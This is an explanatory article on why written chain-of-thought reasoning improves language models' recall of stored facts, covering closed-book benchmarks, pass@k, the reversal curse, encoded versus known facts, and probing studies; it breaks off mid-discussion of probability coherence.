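# Why written reasoning changes a language model's answers to questions of pure recall

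## How a language model answers with and without written reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, and the weights come to store many facts. The facts a model can state from its weights alone, without a search engine or documents, are called its parametric knowledge. Many current models also write text known as a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer.

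Written reasoning clearly helps with long multiplication, because each line of working supplies something the next line needs. It is less clear why it would help with a date, where there is nothing to calculate and a model would seem either to have the answer in its weights or not. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, give the example of the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. The research paper behind their article, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), reports that Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 2019 when it had to reply at once and 2018, the correct year, when it could write first. It also reports similar gains across two sets of factual questions. The model's weights were the same both times, so the difference must come from what happens between question and answer.

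### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each run of the network over a sequence of tokens is called a forward pass, and it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. A five-token answer takes five forward passes, and writing a 500-token reasoning trace first adds 500 more.

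Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same question gets the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model answering directly gives 2019 a probability of 0.45 and 2018 a probability of 0.30. Greedy decoding will return 2019 every time, while sampling at temperature 1 will return 2018 in roughly three tries out of ten. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. Repeated sampling gives better evidence. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked several models each question 100 times at temperature 1 and found that the more often a model repeated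 its most frequent answer, the more often that answer was right.

Each probability depends on all the text so far, including text the model itself produced. This dependence is called conditioning. P(a | q) is the probability of answer a directly after question q. If the model first writes a trace r, the probability of a becomes P(a | q, r), and the overall probability of a is the sum of P(r | q) × P(a | q, r) over all possible traces. This sum need not equal P(a | q), so writing a trace can change the answer, but why the answer should change towards the truth still needs explaining.

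The computation of a token late in a reasoning trace can use both the words before it and the intermediate results that the network computed at each of those words. Nearly all language models are transformers, which hold these results in a long list of numbers, called a state, for every token position. At each layer, the new state is the old state plus the outputs of an attention sublayer and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer. Attention brings in information from other positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time. Because attention never brings in information from later positions, the earlier states don't change when text is added, and the software can keep them in memory for later passes to use.

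### How a transformer looks up a fact

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized example with the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". Attention first carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer there responds to the two names together, and its output weights add attributes that training has linked to that person, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer, then carries these attributes to the last position, where they raise the probability of "basketball".

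Most of the evidence for this sequence comes from experiments that disable part of a network and measure how the answer changes. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 sentences each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which calls for "Apple". They translated the state at the subject's last token into vocabulary words and found that, in the middle and upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring words were ones that Wikipedia passages associate with the subject. In GPT-2, switching off early MLP sublayers at that position cut this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention sublayers cut it by less than 30 percent. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the predicted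 answer fell by up to 60 percent. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 cases, the answer was already the top word in the output of at least one attention sublayer at the final position.

A narrower study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, posted on the Alignment Forum, supports this. The team studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. By the sixth layer, a simple linear readout at the last token of an athlete's name recovered the sport with about 90 percent accuracy. The readout still worked fairly well when the model had seen only the name, which suggests that the model does much of the look-up when it processes the name, regardless of the question.

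That outline is fairly well established for short sentences and small models, but the details are less certain. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8b reaches the answer by adding up contributions from four kinds of component, rather than through a single path. Most of these contributions are too weak to produce the answer alone. Some heads copy attributes of the subject regardless of what the sentence asks for, so they raise the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Others raise the scores of countries in general, whoever the subject is. The right answer scores highest because both groups raise its score.

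The roles of attention and MLP layers in recall also seem to vary between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models. They confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention layers mattered more in the Qwen family. Their interventions at first gave conflicting results on this point, which they resolved with a blunter intervention that sets a module's output to zero. The Qwen exception matters because Qwen3-32B is one of the three models in which Gekhman and colleagues studied reasoning and recall.

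Claims about where a model stores a fact need even more caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a standard tracing method to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, then tried to overwrite them. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8 percent.

Evidence from larger commercial models is more limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate "Texas" step inside the network, and when they replaced it with "California", the model answered Sacramento. A direct answer can thus involve more than one retrieval without written reasoning. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they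 tried.

All of these studies used facts that the model could already complete, because a failed completion leaves no successful look-up to trace. None of them examined the case that needs explaining, in which a model gets a question wrong when it answers directly but gets it right when it writes out its reasoning first.

### Prompted, trained and switchable reasoning

The simplest way to get written reasoning is to ask for it, either with a "zero-shot" prompt, which tells the model to think step by step, or with a "few-shot" prompt, which includes worked examples. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) compares both with direct answering on questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice, a car. It measures the activity of neurons associated with each fact against a baseline, which is their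 activity when the model is asked about that fact alone. In the model Mistral-7B, the neurons for both facts were 11 to 12 percent less active than baseline under direct answering. With the zero-shot prompt, activity was 12 percent above baseline for the first fact but 8 percent below it for the second. With the few-shot prompt, activity was above baseline for both. Prompting keeps the model's weights fixed, but the result depends on the prompt, and worked examples add other text to the model's input.

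Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview write a trace by default because their developers trained them to. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one does not isolate the effect of the writing, since the two also differ in training. Such comparisons also gave mixed results on a test by Wei and colleagues. o1-preview answered 42.7 percent of questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2 percent, but among the smaller models, o1-mini answered 8.1 percent correctly and GPT-4o mini 8.6 percent. o1-mini left 28.5 percent of the questions unattempted, compared with 0.9 percent for GPT-4o mini.

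Hybrid models remove most of this difficulty. A control token or a system instruction switches their reasoning on or off, so researchers can put the same question to the same weights in both modes. Gekhman and colleagues did this with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. The stored facts are the same in both modes, so a difference in accuracy has to come from retrieving them. One remaining confounder is that training may have given the model more practice with reasoning switched on, which would improve its accuracy in that mode for reasons unrelated to the trace. Gekhman and colleagues test for that separately.

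### Closed-book tests

To measure recall, researchers give a model a question and nothing else. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer named this task closed-book question answering in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), and *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) compares it to a student's closed-book exam. Five sets of questions recur in the literature.

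| Test | Size | Origin of the questions | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,610 (test set) | Google searches | When was the last time anyone was on the moon? |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 (test set) | Trivia enthusiasts | Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930? |
| EntityQuestions | Up to 1,000 for each of 24 relations | Templates and Wikidata entries | Where was Arve Furset born? |
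| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Human trainers working against GPT-4 | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | A cleaned subset of SimpleQA | From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree? |

Some of these question sets were built to test something other than memory. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, supplied evidence documents with each question to test reading comprehension, and Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built EntityQuestions to test document search. Without the documents, both test memory. Each question in EntityQuestions follows a fixed template, so a wrong answer is unlikely to reflect trouble understanding the question.

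Wei and colleagues considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for leading models by 2024, so they built SimpleQA to be hard. They included a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong and two trainers independently gave the same answer. They estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are still faulty. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues removed near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), corrected answers and discarded questions that all the leading models they checked got right. They also labelled the questions that need more than simple recall: 3.7 percent need some reasoning and 7.3 percent need several steps, such as finding the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts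 and his first wife. The parametric section of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a newer test, uses only questions that interest many users, have answers supported by Wikipedia and are hard for models.

Because of this filtering, the tests over-represent facts that models tend to miss when answering directly, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning to help. A gain on SimpleQA Verified is therefore weak evidence that reasoning helps with easy questions, such as naming the capital of France.

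### Counting success over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt cannot separate a fact that a model never produces from one that it produces now and then. Pass@k can. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing just k answers would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number n and count the correct ones, c. They then work out what share of all possible selections of k answers from the n would include a correct one. There are C(n, k) such selections, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong answers. Hence

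pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If 2 of 100 samples are correct and k is 10, the chance that a random selection of ten answers misses both correct ones is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 0.81, so pass@10 is about 0.19. Pass@1 is 0.02. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.02)^10, gives 0.18 and is too low on average, while the estimate from counting selections is unbiased. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. Gekhman and colleagues take this method from Chen's 2021 work on code-writing models and use up to 100 samples per question in each mode.

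Guessing also scores better when k is high. If a model can only narrow an event to a 30-year span and picks a year from it at random each time, at least one of 100 attempts will be right about 97 percent of the time. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk in EntityQuestions by using four relations with many possible answers, but about a third of the original SimpleQA questions ask for a date. Comparing two modes at the same k does not remove the problem entirely, because a mode whose guesses cover more years can score higher at large k without improving recall of the date.

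## What counts as pure recall, and why a stored fact can be out of reach

A question of pure recall, as people usually understand it, meets four conditions: one fact is enough to answer it, the model has stored that fact, the model could not have inferred the answer from other facts, and the model gives the answer when asked directly. Many questions meet only some of these conditions.

### Narrowing down and guessing well

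A model asked for the capital of Australia could answer "Canberra" from one stored fact, or it could narrow the answer down from other facts it has stored about Australian cities, such as that Canberra has the parliament and Sydney does not. The answer is the same either way, and looking inside the network does not fully settle which happened. If the model adds up separate contributions, as Chughtai and colleagues found for other facts, Canberra scores highest because some components raise the score of anything Australian and others raise the score of any capital city.

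That is a kind of narrowing down, but the network doesn't have to establish one fact before it can look up the next. In a chain it does, as when a model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. So it makes sense to count Canberra as recall and reserve "inference" for chains, even though a model can run a short chain without writing anything.

A correct educated guess is harder to separate from recall. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to distinguish exact recall from rules of thumb and from random guesses. They treat a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of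 the same query, which removes most random guesses. To study rules of thumb, they use invented people, because a model cannot have memorised anything about them.

They also checked 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a set that researchers have often used to study recall. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on rules of thumb, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised them, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure. Some of the successful "look-ups" in earlier studies may have been good guesses. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists earlier objections of the same sort, including the suggestion that a model simply picks the candidate of the right type closest to the query.

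Recall and guessing seem to rely on different parts of the network. Saynova and colleagues traced which parts mattered for each prediction and found that exact recall depended on MLP sublayers in the middle of the network, consistent with earlier work. Guesses and rules of thumb depended more on late MLP sublayers at the last token.

### A fact learned in one direction

"Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" draw on the same fact. A person who has learned it can usually answer both questions, but a language model often cannot. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented celebrities, so that a model's earlier training could not help.

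They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on a small set of texts. Some of the texts put a description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. When asked for the name that matched a description, the largest model was right 96.7 percent of the time if the description had come first in training, and never if the name had come first. In that second case, the correct name was also no more probable than a random name from the training texts, so drawing more samples would not have helped. Larger models, more paraphrases and extra examples of facts stated in both orders made no difference.

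Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it succeeded 79 percent of the time. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 resulting child–parent pairs and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded on only 33 percent, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This second test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

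The models could deduce the reverse when the forward statement was already in their context, so they did not lack the logic. A model could therefore get around the problem by writing the forward statement itself, but to write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" it first has to come up with Tom Cruise, which is the missing answer.

Training on more text does not remove the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law, the steep fall in frequency from common words to rare ones. Because of it, many facts are mentioned only a few times, and perhaps in only one order. Their remedy was to train on reversed text as well. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in a different way and raised a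 one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from near zero to 50 percent.

Even when training fixes the behaviour, the model may not have learned one fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. Both methods produced correct reversals, but only if training sometimes hid the first entity, so that the model had to predict it from the second. Otherwise, accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of facts where the comparison was possible. The internal states for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart. In one of the models, Gemma-3 4B, a linear classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between a fact and an unrelated one. This fits two separate entries better than one shared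 entry, although a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link.

So a model can store a fact in one direction and not in the other. Whether a reversed question tests recall depends on the orders in which the training data stated the fact. Researchers can control these orders in an experiment but seldom know them for a commercial model.

### Encoded facts and known facts

A pure recall question is one whose answer is a single stored fact and needs no chain of inference. The definition cannot also require that the model answer correctly when asked directly. If it did, a question that a model got wrong without reasoning would not be a recall question for that model, and written reasoning could never improve recall. But without that requirement, researchers need some way to show that a model has stored a fact that it fails to give when asked.

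*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell, without access to a model's weights, whether it has stored a fact. Its opening example is a question about which well-known group gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact (an empty shelf), or may have stored it but be unable to reach it from this question (a lost key). An accuracy score counts both as the same error.

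Their test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten prompts for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Two prompts test whether the model has stored this fact. The first gives the model the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Paterson's name, to continue. The second replaces the unfinished sentence with a question. Four more prompts leave out the passage. Two are direct questions, which ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which ask for the band. Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. The last four prompts are multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

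Calderon and colleagues put every prompt to 13 models eight times, once with reasoning and once without, which comes to about 4.5 million answers. A grading model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, marked them. If c of the eight answers to a prompt q are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

which leaves out partial answers and refusals. The two definitions are then:

- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **at least one** of the two prompts that include the passage. This test always runs without reasoning, so that the model cannot write its way to the answer.
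- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for **all four** of the direct and reverse questions.

Swapping the two ends of a fact does not always produce a fair reversed question. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), the reversed query needs a proper inverse relation that the original fact supports. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so Calderon and colleagues added the director's name to the reverse question about *There's Still Tomorrow*. They dropped facts for which they could not find an unambiguous reverse question.

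### Five profiles

Each fact falls into one of five profiles under these definitions. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for two commercial models, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, and one open-weight model, Gemma3-27B. The paper calls written reasoning "thinking", whether it results from the model's training or from a prompt.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
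|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

Suppose a model can finish the Wikipedia passage about Oasis but cannot answer the bare questions. If reasoning gets it to the answer, the fact falls under recall with thinking, and if not, under recall failure. A model that cannot finish the passage might still reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club and that new bands played there, and so arrive at the right name. That would be inference without encoding. (Calderon and colleagues reserve "recall failure" for facts that a model misses even with reasoning. The term more often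 covers any encoded fact that a model does not produce when asked.)

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without reasoning, they could not recall 26 to 34 percent despite having encoded them, and with reasoning they still missed 11 to 12 percent. GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse, encoding 92 percent and missing 18 percent even with reasoning. All three models had encoded most of the facts they still could not recall. These facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so the results are weak evidence about facts that appear only in obscure documents.

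Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves its storage more than its recall. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent of facts in the smallest model (one billion parameters) to 23 percent in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. Part of that rise is automatic, because a fact can count as a recall failure only if the model has encoded it. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 91 percent in the smallest model to 41 percent in the largest, which is a large improvement in recall.

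### Rare facts and reversed questions

The misses were more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. Researchers have usually explained errors about obscure subjects as a lack of storage, but these figures suggest that access is the bigger problem for strong models.

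The direction of the question also mattered. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9 percent of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74 percent. This gap is much smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found, as one would expect if many of these facts appear in both orders in the training data. The close-to-Wikipedia and everyday wordings never differed significantly in 104 statistical tests.

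The encoding test and the direct questions require the same answer, so looking only at encoded facts could favour the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on all facts, and again within each type of answer (people, places and so on), and the reverse questions were still harder.

In multiple choice, however, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to produce the reversed answer. They argue that if the link were missing, the models should also have difficulty recognising the answer.

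The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because multiple choice can turn a reverse question into several forward ones. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, with Love and Money among the options, can start from the band's name and recall its bassist, without needing a link from Paterson to the band. Recognizing a fact also seems generally easier for a model than producing it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked when two models in training could first handle each fact in various question formats. When a model could already pick out a fact among options or judge a statement about it, it could also handle the fact in another format on schedule in only 3 to 42 percent of cases, excluding true-or-false checks as the second format. When it could already produce the fact, the range was 40 to 90 percent.

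The reversal curse may therefore cover two situations. If a model was trained on a fact in only one order, as GPT-3 was with the invented celebrities, it may have no reverse link. If the training data contained the fact many times in one order and a few times in the other, the model may have a reverse link that is too weak for it to recall the fact from the question alone.

### What reasoning recovers

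Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues put the recovery rate for non-encoded facts at 5 to 15 percent in their chart caption and 5 to 20 percent in the text. Their table of profiles is consistent with only the wider range, since GPT-5-mini came to know about 19 percent of its non-encoded facts through reasoning.

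Written reasoning could improve a model's answers to recall questions in three ways. It might make the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the stored fact, for instance by having it write down related details that act as cues.

The test for luck measures how consistently a model is right. For each question, it takes the share of correct answers among the eight and calculates the chance that a new set of eight would contain at least a required number of correct ones. The question counts as passed if that chance is above one half. A model that was right five times out of eight passes easily if the requirement is one correct answer, but if the requirement is seven, the chance is only about 13 percent and it fails. With a requirement of one, the measure resembles pass@k,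 and more varied answers would improve the score. They would not improve it with a requirement of seven, because a model that spreads its answers more widely cannot also settle on the right one more often.

For most of the models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning improved the score at both low and high requirements, so variety cannot be the main explanation. In the three larger Gemma3 models, however, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, reasoning made at least one correct answer more likely and consistently correct answers less likely, as one would expect from variety. GPT-4.1, also prompted to reason, improved modestly on both measures. The benefit may therefore depend on training, although these models differ in many other ways.

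The case against inference is weaker. Calderon and colleagues point out that each question needs only one fact and that the gains are concentrated on encoded facts. But a model that has encoded a fact has probably also encoded other facts about the same subject, which it would need to infer the answer. They accept that this explains part of the pattern. The comparison also relies on very few non-encoded facts in the strongest models. Gemini-3-Pro had only about 40, and reasoning recovered about six of them. Retrieval remains the simpler explanation for questions like these, but the experiment does not rule out inference.

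### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one prompt out of two, and as known only if it passes four out of four. That difference alone creates a gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. Suppose the passage had no effect, and a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each prompt about any fact. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts and know 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent of them. This gap of 33 points is about the size of GPT-5's.

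The same arithmetic alone can produce the result for rare facts. If the pass rate were 95 percent for popular facts and 85 percent for rare ones, the two groups would differ by only 2 points in encoding but by 29 points in knowledge.

A model that can answer one version of a question can usually answer the other, so real results are not independent and the definitions probably contribute less than this. Calderon and colleagues tried other cut-offs for the grade, up to 0.99, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. The result therefore does not depend on the 0.5 cut-off, but these tests kept the one-out-of-two and four-out-of-four rules. A cleaner measure of access would compare the pass rates for the same question asked directly and asked after the passage.

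Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides do not have this problem. Direct and reverse questions each require two passes out of two. Knowledge requires four out of four both with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 rose from 62 percent without reasoning to 84 percent with it. The finding that reasoning helps with these facts is therefore more secure than the estimate of how many facts are stored but out of reach.

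The passage, which averages about 100 words, might also let a model infer the missing name without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing endings that the preceding text does not give away. In their instructions, for example, they reject "South Africa" as the ending of "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa" because a reader could supply it without knowing anything about the airline. But a language model did the screening, and it may have let through endings that a strong model could infer. Most of the endings are not obvious, since the smallest Gemma3 model encoded only 14 percent of the facts, but a larger model has stored more related facts that it can use to narrow the options. Testing models on passages about invented people and bands would show how often a strong model can guess the ending.

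### Correct answers that models almost never produce

*From Storage to Access* (2026) describes a wider shift towards treating factual errors as failures of access, on the grounds that a model's greedy answer gives only a lower bound on what it has stored. Much of the earlier evidence comes from models' internal states. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong answers to a question. It defines the model's knowledge of the fact, K, as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The model has *hidden knowledge* if scores from its internal states give a higher K than any scores from its output probabilities.

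The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the model's internal states. One question was which company produced the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

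Across about 1,700 questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the probe found on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best output-based score. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, all 1,000 were wrong for 56 percent of the questions. They then added the correct answer by hand, and for 9 percent of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, which included requiring the correct answer to have a probability below 1 percent.

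Repeated sampling can't reach these facts, at least at this scale. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. When they made sure the correct answer was among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0 percent. The models answered without reasoning, so the experiment leaves open whether writing out their reasoning first would have produced the missing answers.

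*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found similar results on multiple-choice questions, where probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. But the signal a probe finds may be weak evidence of stored facts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered "yes" every time. A probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions very well, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" could separate them nearly as well. The model was biased towards "yes", and correcting that bias with a single number raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

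A constant bias of this kind cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how answers rank against each other. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is more troublesome for those results. When models wrote free answers, a classifier that used ten surface features of the answer text did at least as well as the probes, so a probe might be recognising what correct answers tend to look like. Their study mainly used logic problems, so it is unclear how far this applies to facts about buses and record labels.

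Calderon and colleagues suggest a simpler reading of hidden knowledge. The model may be able to produce the fact in the right context, but the question may not provide that context. Still, the two measures are not interchangeable, because *Inside-Out* tests whether a model's internal states favour the correct answer once it is supplied, while the encoding test requires the model to produce the answer itself.

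### Why the form of a question matters

If a model kept each fact in one place, then once it could produce a fact in one format and was competent in another, it should manage the fact in the second format too. Elhelo and colleagues tested this on facts such as countries' capitals, with formats that included open questions, gaps to fill in, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 48 percent of the 1,031 cases they could test in OLMo-3-7B, the model did not manage the fact in the second format when expected.

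They then searched other models for small groups of components that supported one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling such a group for a country's official language cut accuracy in that format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 percent. The model seems to have partly separate routes to the same fact, and a question may trigger a weak one.

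Written reasoning appears to let the model use the other routes. Elhelo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which country a landmark is in. When they disabled the components for the format they were testing, the model lost 20 to 72 percent of its accuracy with direct answers but only 12 to 30 percent with a chain of thought. When they disabled the components for a different format, it lost at most 8 percent with direct answers and 11 to 31 percent with a chain of thought. So the reasoning relied on components that direct answers hardly used. The damage was artificial, and these were all well-known facts that the intact model could already give in every format. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the same rerouting helps an intact model recall facts it otherwise misses.

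Psychologists have described something similar in people. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson argued in 1973 that access to a memory depends on how well the cue matches the conditions in which the person learned it. In the *tip-of-the-tongue* state, which Roger Brown and David McNeill studied in 1966, a person cannot produce a word they feel sure they know, and often finds it by going over related things. People can also often recognise an answer that they could not recall. Both *Inside-Out* and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* draw the comparison, though Calderon and colleagues limit it to function and do not claim that models remember as people do. People in the tip-of-the-tongue state feel that they know the word, but neither study tested whether a model can distinguish a fact it has stored but cannot reach from one it never learned.

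## What writing first can and cannot add to an answer

A reasoning trace might add three things to an answer: information about the world, computation and inference. It is surprising that writing first helps with recall questions because they seem to involve "no new computation", but that phrase does not distinguish between the three.

In a closed-book test, a reasoning trace adds no information about the world, because everything in it comes from the question, the model's weights and the random numbers used to pick tokens. The random numbers are new, but they are unrelated to facts such as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington.

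A reasoning trace always adds computation, because the model runs a forward pass for every token, even if the tokens are gibberish. Experiments with filler tokens test whether models can use this extra computation.

Each line of a long multiplication adds an inference, but reasoning about a recall question may contain none. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that a model might find it easier to recall that Canberra is Australia's capital after going through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. Neither implies that the answer is Canberra. In their view, the right reasoning for recall is whatever helps the model retrieve the fact, and it need not be deductive or even make sense to a human reader.

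So writing before answering does literally add computation. It is still puzzling that writing helps with recall questions, since they leave no conclusion to infer. On SimpleQA Verified, Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that reasoning helped more with complex questions, meaning those that need reasoning or several steps, than with simple ones. Only about 100 of the 1,000 questions were complex, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

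### Why a coherent predictor would gain nothing

Probability theory gives a more exact version of the puzzle. A model's overall chance of giving answer a after reasoning is an average over all the traces r that it might write. The law of total probability requires this average to equal the chance of giving a directly:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r).

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives an example with only two possibilities to average over. Several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful with probability 0.258 and careless with probability 0.742. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. A forecaster who accepted those four figures and still put the overall chance at 0.40 would be incoherent.

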